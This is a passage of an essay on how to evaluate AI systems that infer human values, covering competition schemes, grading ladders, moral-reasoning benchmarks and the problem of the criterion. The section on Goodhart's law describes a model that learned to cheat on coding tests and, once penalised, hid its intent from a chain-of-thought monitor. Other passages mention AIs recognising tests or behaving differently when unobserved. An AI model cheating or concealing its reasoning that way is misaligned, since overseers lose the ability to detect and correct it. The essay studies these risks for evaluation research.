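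## Can the AI's way of working be tested where its conclusions cannot?

Prediction, endorsement, reflective stability and convergence all test a finished theory. Another approach is to test the AI system that wrote it. Hospitals judge laboratories this way. An outside body sends blood samples with known contents to a laboratory, and if the laboratory measures them correctly, doctors trust it with patients' samples. This works because the laboratory handles both kinds of sample the same way. Researchers could similarly test an AI on questions with known answers and then trust its account of what Ana values, but producing that account may need a different kind of reasoning from answering the test questions.

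### A competition on questions with answers

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes a scheme of this kind by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for reasoning. One system might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to general principles. The systems might also differ in how much fit with the data they would give up for a simpler theory. They would compete on questions whose answers people can check, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would then ask the winners the questions they cannot check, and trust the answers.

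Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan. He puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that people could in principle create AIs that work out the correct answers to major moral questions, by this route or another. He thinks AIs that fell short would probably still get closer to the right answers than people do. One of his reasons is that people gained some philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them for reproducing, not for philosophy. The 60% is his personal estimate for any route, not the probability that Shulman's competition would work.

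The main objection is that skill on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones, which Bentham's Bulldog accepts as a real possibility. Success in checkable fields might come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting with the right intuitions. A constitution that favours simple theories should do well in physics. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account of someone's values from several absurd ones. So a constitution that won a physics contest could still lead an AI to misjudge Ana's values by favouring simple accounts of them.

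A perfect record on checkable questions would still leave this doubt. Suppose a researcher must choose between two theories of Ana's values and is 50% sure that the winner's skill carries over. The winner picks the right theory 80% of the time if its skill carries over and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The researcher should then be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% confident in the winner's choice. Even if the winner were always right when its skill carried over, that confidence would rise only to 75%. Going higher would require evidence that the skill does carry over.

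Bentham's Bulldog replies that nothing else seems to get people much closer to the right answers. If reasoning that works everywhere else fails in ethics, he finds it hard to see how anyone could be sure of an AI's conclusions. In the comments at Forethought, a reader objected that people can also judge whether an AI's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, instead of relying on a track record alone. Someone replied that philosophical questions could be added if people are already confident of the answers. The reader thought this was better but still avoided the question of how people decide which philosophical answers are right.

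Researchers could get some evidence about carry-over by comparing results across checkable fields. If the constitutions that do best in mathematics also do best at forecasting and at recovering values that a programmer has planted in simulated people, their advantage looks general. If a different constitution does best in each field, the recovery test is the most relevant of the three because it is closest to research on human values.

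### Grading the next generation

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder", which doesn't need an answer key. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they do philosophy, and developers use the grades to improve them. Once some systems are better than the philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. Graders assess how competent the work is, not whether they agree with it. A philosopher who rejects utilitarianism should still give a high grade to a utilitarian AI that states its premises clearly and answers the best objections.

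The ladder relies on the idea that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a celebrated moral philosopher, does very good work than to match it. The idea is less certain than it seems, and a commenter on the post said it wasn't obvious at all. Most people who recognise the quality of Parfit's work do so after other philosophers have spent decades reading and criticising it. The ladder's graders would have to judge work that nobody had yet examined, and persuasive writing could mislead them.

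Small errors could also build up. If each generation of graders has a 95% chance of passing on a sound standard, and no later generation repairs a mistake, the chance that the standard survives ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. People could repeat some of the grading themselves at every step, but only while they could still follow the arguments.

Grading competence separately from agreement may not be fully possible either. Bentham's Bulldog says that an AI which concludes that the Earth is flat must have reasoned badly somewhere, so graders may sometimes count a wrong answer against it. In ethics, they would have to decide which conclusions are that bad. If they never count a conclusion against the AI, the ladder might lead to several ethical views. The ideal Kantian might be exactly as competent as the ideal utilitarian, and then better and better philosophers would go on disagreeing.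 Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several ladders and trusting the conclusions on which they converge, though AI systems with similar training might converge on a shared mistake.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

Shulman's competition and the ladder are both ways to find AIs that are good at philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith asks more specifically for AIs that do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection. He works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

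Carlsmith thinks an important job of philosophy is to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning how a system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. His example is whether medical experiments on pigs are morally acceptable. People can extend their existing moral practices to this question in more than one way, and perhaps none of those ways is objectively correct. They may still care which one an AI uses, because they favour one themselves. Teaching an AI to do ethics may therefore be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

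This matters for a theory of values because such a theory includes how someone's values extend to new cases. Suppose an AI learns what Ana means by "letting people down" and has to apply it to a chatbot colleague. It might extend her concept in a way that is consistent and elegant but that she would never accept. A contest in physics wouldn't expose this mistake, because it isn't a mistake of logic or evidence.

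Carlsmith separates two things an AI needs:

- **Capability:** it is able to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection.
- **Disposition:** it actually does that kind of philosophy when the occasion arises, and not some other kind.

He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, since a superintelligence would know better than people do how people extend their concepts. He worries more about disposition. An AI could predict perfectly what Ana would say about the chatbot and then act on a different idea of what counts as letting people down. An exam mainly tests capability, and an AI that knows it is sitting an exam may behave differently afterwards.

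Training the right disposition is hard partly because ethics gives no empirical feedback. Carlsmith compares ethical conclusions with forecasts about the next decade, which are also hard to grade today. Forecasters can at least make predictions for next month and check them, or practise on past questions. In ethics, people can find out which views became popular, but they can't infer from that which views were right.

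A theory of what people value is slightly easier to test than a theory of ethics, because it makes claims about people. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth consisted of facts about what people would care about in certain conditions, an AI could find it out more easily, since such facts can be checked. They can be checked for simple conditions, such as an evening without pressure from colleagues, but this is much harder for ideal reflection, which nobody can carry out.

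Asking people doesn't always solve the problem. In Carlsmith's example, an AI may need to know whether some way of presenting information would manipulate Ana, but it can foresee that her answer will be yes or no depending on how it words the question. Choosing a wording already requires a view about manipulation. Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve all such questions now. They can recognise plain misbehaviour, such as an AI lying about its motives, without sophisticated philosophy, and they could use well-behaved AIs to help with subtler cases.

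### Does anyone know what good philosophical method is?

To grade a philosopher's method, someone needs an idea of what a good method looks like. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, has argued for years that nobody has a good enough idea of this. He calls the subject metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers do and why it sometimes works. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he reports making little progress on it and asks why almost nobody else is trying, given that people may soon depend on AIs' philosophical competence. Of four people concerned with AI safety whom he had asked privately, one expected the problem to be fairly easy and had an unpublished idea for solving it, and another hoped to leave it to uploaded human minds.

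If Wei Dai is right, both schemes have a gap. The ladder's initial graders would rely on a sense of quality they can't explain, and nobody could say whether it still works on philosophy unlike their own. Shulman's competition avoids defining good philosophy only by assuming that good science will produce it. Wei Dai has since discussed with Forethought whether AIs' philosophical competence will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

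A commenter on Wei Dai's post replied that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality. He said he had learned more about confusing questions, including what his own values were, by building a company than by thinking alone. He thought good philosophy should make people more capable in the world, so it could be tested in practice. Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clear up. The commenter's answer is more convincing for a partly empirical question, such as why people do what they do, than for whether Ana ought to put her family first. Practical success is also a risky measure because an AI could become very effective at persuading people and building organisations while being wrong about what people value.

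The same commenter thought there may be no correct method for philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Someone else pointed out that this would make the problem more urgent. If good method depends on what people endorse, an AI can't discover it just by being clever, so people need to work out which methods they endorse before they delegate. This is close to Carlsmith's position, though he thinks people only need to get the next few steps right.

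### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

Researchers have begun to grade how AI systems reason about moral cases, without waiting for a theory of philosophical method, but most published tests still concentrate on the verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 asked the models to justify their answers.

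Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, set out what better tests would involve in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by imitating the moral reasoning in its training data without any stable commitments of its own. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the roadmap's "facsimile problem".

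The roadmap recommends exposing imitation with cases that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. In one, a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. According to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a news report on the roadmap, the case resembles incest but has different ethical implications. A model that relies on surface patterns will probably object for the wrong reason.

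The roadmap also recommends changing one detail of a case at a time. UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine that interviewed co-author Joshua May, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. It matters whether the lie is part of planning a surprise party, but not whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its answer only in response to the first kind of detail. Some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though the roadmap proposes tests and doesn't report results.

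Tests that vary details would transfer well to research on values. An AI should become less confident that pressure explains why Ana stays late if it learns that she still does so after her colleagues have stopped asking her to, but not if it learns that her office has moved to the third floor. Researchers can agree on both requirements without agreeing on what Ana values.

### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to grade moral reasoning by its process. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some about everyday advice and others about decisions that an AI would make on its own. One is whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote a rubric for each dilemma, listing at least 20 things that good reasoning about it should include or avoid. The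 rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in all.

Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model reads another model's reasoning and decides whether that reasoning fulfils each criterion. Each fulfilled criterion raises or lowers the score according to its weight. A perfect response scores 100, and a response that fulfils only the detrimental criteria scores 0.

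The researchers checked that the rubrics reward reasoning rather than conclusions. For 30 of the dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite courses of action. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which is not a significant difference. The rubrics did separate the experts' good arguments from deliberately mediocre and poor ones. MoReBench therefore roughly meets the ladder's requirement, since it rewards competence whatever the conclusion. For the same reason, it can't be used to decide between two well-argued conclusions.

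Chiu and colleagues report that models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their moral reasoning scores on the benchmark. If that is right, the models that win a contest on checkable questions, as in Shulman's scheme, might be no better at ethics than those that lose.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that finding. Strong models had scored only about 60–75% on MoReBench, but nobody had given the models and the philosophers the same task. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics contained.

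| Model | Score for its own analysis of the dilemma | Share of the philosophers' rubric in its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' rubrics also included many points that the philosophers' rubrics did not. Part of the high overlap may therefore come from the models listing more points, which makes matches more likely.

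Zhu and Lazar then looked at how the philosophers had worded their criteria. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 flagged many of the criteria as too specific, and after a check by Gemini 3.1 Pro the researchers replaced 44% of them with more general versions. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some rise was inevitable because more general criteria are easier to meet, and the models used to rewrite the criteria were among the 13 tested. The result still shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording.

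The most puzzling result is that, after the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. Perhaps this level of moral reasoning is easy for any language model, or perhaps the test no longer separates good reasoning from a list of sensible remarks. Either way, a test on which nearly every model scores about the same can't show whether skill in mathematics carries over to ethics. Finding no relationship on MoReBench is therefore weak evidence against Shulman's scheme.

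### Lazar's assessment

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), Lazar sums up his laboratory's results and distinguishes local competence, reasoning well about one case, from global competence, giving coherent judgements across many cases. He thinks local competence is solved or solvable for short written cases. He counts a response as good if it is well reasoned and within the range of socially acceptable views, and he doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have right answers.

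The evidence on local competence has become more favourable as the tests have grown. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues had judges compare people's and models' analyses of 12 cases. The models did at least as well as people on tidy descriptions, but several did worse when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 generated cases and found that irrelevant material changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on their moral content. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Lazar's own group, so replication by others would be valuable.

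Global competence is weaker. To measure it, Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each statement clearly better than the one before. An invented example would run from saving one life to saving a thousand. Models then chose between each statement and each of 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the higher it is on its ladder. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a model with only its initial training on text scored 10%. Models were less coherent on statements unlike those developers use in alignment training. Lazar suspects that training gives models a stable character that doesn't extend far beyond the training material, but he hasn't yet tested this.

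Incoherence of that kind would be a serious fault in an AI that studies values, because it would have to extend Ana's values to situations outside its training. An AI can also know what is right and fail to do it. Lazar's group found that models often refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are absurd or unjust. Lazar attributes this to how developers train the models, not to a lack of understanding. An AI could likewise describe good research practice perfectly and still ignore a result that contradicted its theory of Ana.

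Documentation would help to catch this. An AI system could record the theories it rejected, the data it left out, and when it settled on its conclusion, so that other people could look for faulty steps. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system that keeps a similar record, dividing moral advice into 20 steps, from a first intuition through conflicts with ethical principles to a final evaluation. But the system gave itself its high marks for quality. And a record shows only what an AI wrote down, which may differ from what produced its conclusion.

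### When the test becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships tended to break down once governments used them to control the economy. The usual summary of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Any criterion for judging a theory of values, or the AI that proposes one, can fail in the same way.

Suppose that 90% of competent AIs and 30% of incompetent ones pass a test of moral reasoning. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of competence. If developers train their systems on the test until 99% of the competent ones and 95% of the incompetent ones pass, the ratio falls to 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A pass is now almost no evidence of competence, even though the average score has risen.

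In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this happens. They treated one large model's ratings as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate them, and then selected text that the smaller models rated highly. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the best imitation rating, the true rating followed

true rating = d(α − βd)

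where d measures how far the selection has moved the text away from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true rating rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to 0 at d = 10. The imitation rating keeps rising the whole time, so someone who could see only that rating would have no reason to stop.

A more recent experiment shows that the law also applies to a test of process. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the checks could fail. The model often wrote its intention to cheat in its reasoning. A monitor, itself a model, that read this reasoning caught 95% of the two main kinds of cheating, compared with 60%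 for one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

An AI trained to show good reasoning about values could go wrong in the same way. It might learn to mention objections and admit uncertainty because graders reward these things, while reaching its conclusions by some other process. Researchers have an incentive to train AIs to show such reasoning. Lazar sees rubrics as a tremendous resource for new training data, and Snoswell and colleagues argue that good evaluations can improve models' moral behaviour. They may well be right, but a rubric is much less useful as a test once it has been used for training.

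### Keeping some criteria out of training

Developers could train an AI on some criteria and keep others only for testing. For example, they might reward it for predicting people's choices and for meeting MoReBench-style rubrics, but never train it to recover planted values or to write accounts that people prefer to a foil. If the AI improves on all four, the training has probably improved its research, but if it improves only on the two it was trained on, it has probably just learned to satisfy those tests.

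Holding back questions is a weaker precaution than holding back a whole criterion. Chiu and colleagues keep 500 of their scenarios private, which stops models from memorising the answers. But the private rubrics give credit for the same features as the public ones. A model that had learned to satisfy one set of rubrics would probably satisfy the other, and its private score would wrongly look like independent confirmation.

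Held-out criteria also become less informative if developers keep testing against them. Suppose an incompetent AI has a 30% chance of passing a held-out test, and its developers retrain it and try again each time it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The developers have selected for passing the test, even though they never trained the AI on it. When they report that an AI passed, they should therefore also report how many versions failed.

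A developer who holds a useful test back from training gives up a chance to improve the system. An AI that has never received feedback from the people it describes may keep making a mistake that they could easily have corrected. Developers could reduce this loss by letting people correct the AI's accounts during training and saving the comparison with foils for the end.

Secrecy will also be hard to maintain with a capable AI, which may guess the held-out criteria from published research or recognise when it is being tested. Tests would be harder to recognise inside ordinary work. While the AI is studying hundreds of real people, researchers could occasionally slip in records from a simulated person whose values they chose, and see whether it works as carefully on that case as on the ones it knows someone will check.

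## Does writing down a criterion already assume the values being sought?

Even if an AI works carefully when nobody is checking, its results could still be hard to judge. Suppose it proposes four theories of what Ana values most, and researchers test each one in four ways. The scores below are invented. Prediction is the percentage of Ana's held-out choices that the theory predicts correctly. Endorsement is Ana's rating, out of 100, of how well the theory describes her today, and stability is her rating after a month of reading and discussion. Convergence is the percentage of ten methods whose results fit the theory.

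| What Ana values most | Prediction | Endorsement | Stability | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her career | **84** | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Her family | 66 | **90** | 60 | 50 |
| Time to paint | 58 | 40 | **80** | 30 |
| Financial security | 75 | 65 | 55 | **90** |

A different answer comes out best under each criterion, and the choice of criterion matters to Ana. An assistant that used prediction would protect the evenings she spends at work. One that used endorsement would help her get home, one that used stability would look for a job with shorter hours for her, and one that used convergence would help her build up savings.

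To trust one column over the others, researchers need a view about Ana that the table doesn't contain. If they go by prediction, they assume that what she does shows her values better than what she says. If they go by endorsement, they assume she already knows her values, and if they go by stability, that she will be a better judge in a month. If they go by convergence, they assume there is one thing for all ten methods to find. The fifth criterion, a reliable research process, doesn't help because the same AI proposed all four theories.

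Averaging the columns doesn't avoid the choice either. With equal weights, financial security comes first with 71.25 and family second with 66.5. If endorsement counts double, family comes first with 71.2 to financial security's 70.

Critics could make four charges against anyone who writes down a criterion for theories of values:

- **Circularity:** researchers can justify the criterion only by pointing to true accounts, which they needed the criterion to find.
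- **Choice of mental states:** by choosing the criterion, they decide in advance whether habits, cravings, present opinions or later judgements count as values.
- **Choice of people:** they also decide whose values, and whose opinions about them, count.
- **Thresholds:** how high a score they demand depends on how bad they think a mistake would be.

### The problem of the criterion

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, the charge of circularity goes back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, and modern philosophers discuss it mainly because of Roderick Chisholm. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) explained it with a pile of apples. People can sort good apples from bad ones because they know how each kind looks, feels and tastes. To sort true beliefs from false ones, they need a good method. They could test a method by checking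 whether it picks out true beliefs, but then they must already know which beliefs are true.

Research on values risks the same circularity. When two blood tests for a disease conflict, doctors can compare both with biopsy results from many patients to see which test is usually right. Researchers have no equivalent of a biopsy for Ana's values. They need a criterion to tell which account of her values is true, but to check that criterion they need some accounts they already know are true.

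Chisholm described three responses. "Methodists" start with a criterion and accept whatever passes it. "Particularists" start with things they take themselves to know and fit the criterion to those. Sceptics say that neither can get started. Chisholm, a particularist, objected that methodists have no reason for their sweeping rule, and that it may throw out good beliefs along with bad ones. His example was David Hume, whose rule that knowledge must come from experience left people knowing little beyond their own sensations. A methodist about values who judged only by people's daily behaviour would have to say that a smoker who has failed to quit ten times values smoking above his health.

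Chisholm admitted that particularism begs the question, meaning it assumes what it is supposed to prove, but he thought the other two responses did too. The sceptic assumes that nobody can answer either question without first answering the other, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sceptic has no independent reason for this. So a sceptic about research on values can't treat scepticism as the neutral position.

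This circularity also isn't unique to values. It is just as much a problem for what people know from sight and memory, and few people stop trusting their eyes because of it. Researchers have to start somewhere because of it, but that is no reason to think they are worse placed than other scientists. The choices of which mental states and which people to consider are more particular to research on values.

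### Which states of mind count as values?

Research on well-being faces a similar difficulty. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one term rests on a value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes go with lower well-being. Researchers can measure this correlation only after someone decides what well-being is. Psychologists use at least three definitions: a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, and functioning well.

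How researchers define well-being limits what they can find. In Alexandrova's examples, researchers who measure life satisfaction can't discover a person who is doing well but complains all the time, and those who measure pleasant feelings can't discover a tortured artist who is doing well, no matter how eagerly she endorses her life.

Criteria for theories of values have similar blind spots, at least when researchers use only one:

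| Only criterion | A value it could not reveal |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Loyalty to a friend who has never needed Ana's help |
| Endorsement | Her pleasure in being needed at work, if she denies it |
| Stability | A grudge that she holds today but would give up after thinking it over |
| Convergence | A grief that she mentions only in her diary |

A researcher could define Ana's values as whatever best predicts her choices, which would make "Ana values her family most" a claim about psychology, with no judgement about what is good for her. This works as long as nobody acts on the result. But once an assistant uses the theory to help Ana, it will protect her late nights if they count as a value and may not if they count as a habit. People want theories of values from AI mainly for purposes like this, so the definition is unlikely to stay neutral.

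Most alignment researchers have made this choice without discussing it. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 9% treated values as principles. The readers who scored the papers agreed on this question about 85% of the time, so the imbalance is probably real.

In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed, Dung argues that claims about whether an AI system is aligned are mixed claims too. Developers often measure how helpful a chatbot is by asking hired raters which of its answers they find more helpful. Suppose the raters underestimate how much long, nuanced answers help people, because such answers take effort to read. A training method that succeeds by the raters' standard would then have achieved less than its developers believe. Dung notes that none of the abstracts of the empirical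 studies he cites identifies any assumption as ethical or normative, though he says only a full review of the literature could show how common this is.

### Whose values count?

Researchers testing a theory about a group must also decide how to weigh its members. Suppose 900 people in a town have one set of priorities and 100 have another. Theory X correctly predicts 90% of the majority's choices but 20% of the minority's, while theory Y predicts 80% of both. Averaged over everyone, X scores 83% and Y scores 80%. If researchers instead score each theory by the group it predicts worst, X gets 20% and Y gets 80%. Even an apparently neutral rule like "choose the theory with the best predictions" therefore requires researchers to decide first how much it matters to be right about the minority.

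Of the papers in Smart and colleagues' sample, 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values an AI should follow. In one unusually frank paper, a team that had trained a version of the language model GPT-3 on human feedback wrote that this aligned it with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the team's own labellers and researchers.

Alexandrova describes two ways scientists can go wrong here. The first, which she calls imposition, is to build into their research a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, some eminent economists proposed measuring a nation's well-being by how much its people's pleasant feelings outweigh their unpleasant ones, but citizens could fairly object that kindness, mutual trust and justice matter too. The second, inattention, is to make a value judgement without noticing. Her example is a UK Treasury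 economist who told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what "evaluation" means.

An AI system could make both mistakes on a much larger scale. If its developers tell it to find the theory that most people endorse, and it does so in a hundred countries, it has overruled a minority in each of them without anyone having discussed whether it should.

### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence never makes a theory certain, so someone has to decide when it is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call this inductive risk. *Inductive Risk* quotes a more recent version by Heather Douglas, who says that scientists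 should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set the burden of proof accordingly.

A simple formula shows how the cost affects the threshold. Let p be the probability that a theory is right, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of failing to act on it if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected cost of pM, so acting is better when

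p > F / (F + M)

Suppose researchers are 75% confident that Ana puts her family first. If an assistant only reminds her to leave at six, a mistaken reminder is a small nuisance (F = 1) and a missing one may make her miss an evening with her son (M = 2). The threshold is 1/3, so 75% is enough. If the assistant is considering turning down a promotion on her behalf, a mistake would be much worse (F = 9) and leaving the decision to her does little harm (M = 1). The threshold is then 90%, so the same evidence is too weak.

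Researchers could reply that their job is to report the 75% and let others decide what to do. This answers much of the charge, since the harm a mistake would do doesn't change what Ana values or how strongly the evidence supports a theory. But before they report anything, researchers have to decide how many people to interview and which unclear answers to leave out, and these decisions make some mistakes more likely than others. Dung points out that wrongly judging an AI system to be aligned may often be worse than wrongly judging it to be misaligned, and that such judgements affect which systems companies release.

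### Starting from clear cases

Chisholm's own response suggests a way to choose between criteria. Researchers could collect cases in which hardly anyone disputes what a person values. For example, a father who runs into a burning house for his daughter values her life, and a woman who pays a clinic to help her stop gambling doesn't value gambling above everything else. Researchers could then reject any criterion that gets many of these cases wrong.

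Testing criteria on clear cases would eliminate some bad ones, but the choice of cases could decide between the better ones. Suppose that endorsement gets 35 of 40 clear cases right and prediction gets 28. Many cases are clear only because the person said what she valued and everyone believed her, and endorsement will get those right almost automatically. If the researchers had taken their cases from fraud trials, where people's statements are often false, prediction might have scored higher.

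People can also be badly wrong about which cases are clear. In 1851 the American doctor Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness. If slaveholders had chosen the clear cases, they would have rejected any criterion under which running away was evidence that a person valued freedom.

Even a good collection of clear cases might not help researchers decide what Ana values most, because all four theories could agree about the father, the gambler and everyone else in it. Researchers could use the clear cases to choose between the theories only by assuming that a criterion that works on clear cases also works on hard ones.

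The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Amico criticised Chisholm for giving no independent reason to prefer particularism. Chisholm answered that particularists can at least give a reasonable account of knowledge, while methodists and sceptics make no progress. In research on values, a small set of clear cases would allow some progress, but people who disagree about the theories should choose the cases together.

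### How thermometers improved without a standard

Early makers of thermometers faced the same kind of circularity. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the temperature, which they could measure only with thermometers. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists gradually solved the problem by using each imperfect standard to build a better one, a process he calls epistemic iteration.

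1. People began with how hot or cold things felt.
2. They built instruments without numbers, in which a fluid rose when things felt hotter. They trusted these instruments because they mostly agreed with sensation, and then used them to correct sensation. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the instrument gives one reading.
3. They added number scales based on fixed points such as boiling water. Later they found that water doesn't always boil at the same temperature, and they defined the fixed points more carefully.
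4. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers with air of different densities agreed well. Regnault therefore preferred air, without having to assume how any substance expands.

Researchers studying values could work similarly. They could start with what people say they value, use records of behaviour to find statements that are probably insincere, and use further interviews to find behaviour that people regard as a lapse. Regnault's check would be particularly useful because it doesn't require researchers to assume anything about what Ana values. They can mark a method down if it gives a different account of her when another interviewer uses it or when the questions come in another order.

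Alexandrova's work gives some reason for optimism, because she thinks facts have already improved scientists' value judgements. Developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans raised in institutions. She opposes leaving facts to scientists and values to philosophers, because that would waste what scientists have learned about both.

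But a method can give perfectly consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. The records of Ana's office door are the same every time anyone reads them, but they show only when she was there. Thermometer makers also mostly agreed that finer readings, fewer contradictions and a wider range were improvements. Researchers on values may disagree about what counts as an improvement. One team might start from Ana's choices and treat her regrets as noise, while another starts from her statements and treats her late nights as lapses. Both teams could become more precise every year while their conclusions moved further apart. Reflective equilibrium can lead to different conclusions for the same reason.

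The starting point matters less when researchers correct their work over many steps than when they take a single step, because more of the results can surprise them. It could still decide the outcome if each team explains away the same kind of evidence every time.

### Criteria that rivals could share

People who disagree about values might still agree on some tests. A devout Catholic and a secular liberal, for example, could both accept that a theory of Ana's values shouldn't contradict itself and that its author shouldn't have lied to her to get her approval. Such "thin" criteria assume little about what is worth valuing, so they are less likely to favour one side from the start.

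A survey of 1,000 Americans, which researchers ran before the release of ChatGPT, gives some evidence that people can agree on procedures. Earlier surveys in the same series had found that people disagreed about moral issues but said they were willing to let a process such as democracy settle them. The new survey described three very capable AI systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. Participants considered five ways of choosing an AI's instructions:

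- whatever the company that made the AI wants
- what a wide range of people say they prefer when the AI asks them
- the values of the people using the AI
- what those users would do if they had a very long time to think about it
- whatever the AI believes will have the best outcome for society, after it has considered many possibilities

Letting the company decide did very badly, especially when the researchers asked which AI people would trust. Going by the users' values did well for two of the three systems, but not for the government adviser. Options that involved reflection generally did better than those that didn't, and aiming for the best outcome for society did best across the three systems.

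The result is weaker evidence of shared criteria than it looks. People with opposite views could both choose "the best outcome for society" because each expects the AI to agree with them. The researchers give a similar example, in which religious people of different denominations might all be happy for God to settle a moral dispute because they all expect God to be on their side. Their agreement might not last once the answer came. The survey also told people that the assistant was extremely wise and very good at carrying out the intent of its instructions, which removed some of the main reasons for doubt. And the participants were choosing instructions for an AI rather than a test for a theory.

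Agreement on a criterion can still help make research legitimate. In a blog post, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova argues that the science of well-being can be legitimate without getting well-being "right", but that scientists have to make their value judgements openly, include the people concerned and pay attention to conflicts of values. Dung makes a similar recommendation for alignment research and suggests panels of citizens, though he thinks researchers should treat public opinion as one factor among several. These are good reasons to consult people about a criterion, but they don't show that the criterion picks out true theories, because people can still agree on a bad test through an open and inclusive process.

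Another drawback of thin criteria is that many theories pass them. All four theories of what Ana values most are consistent, and the AI could have reached each of them without deceiving her. To choose between them, researchers will have to add a test that somebody disputes.

### Reporting several answers

Researchers may not need to choose a criterion. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies to Alexandrova that scientists can put the disputed definition in an if-clause, as in "if well-being is life satisfaction, then happiness doesn't always lead to well-being." Someone who rejects the definition can still accept the whole sentence. Peters adds that scientists could report how many people in a community endorse each definition.

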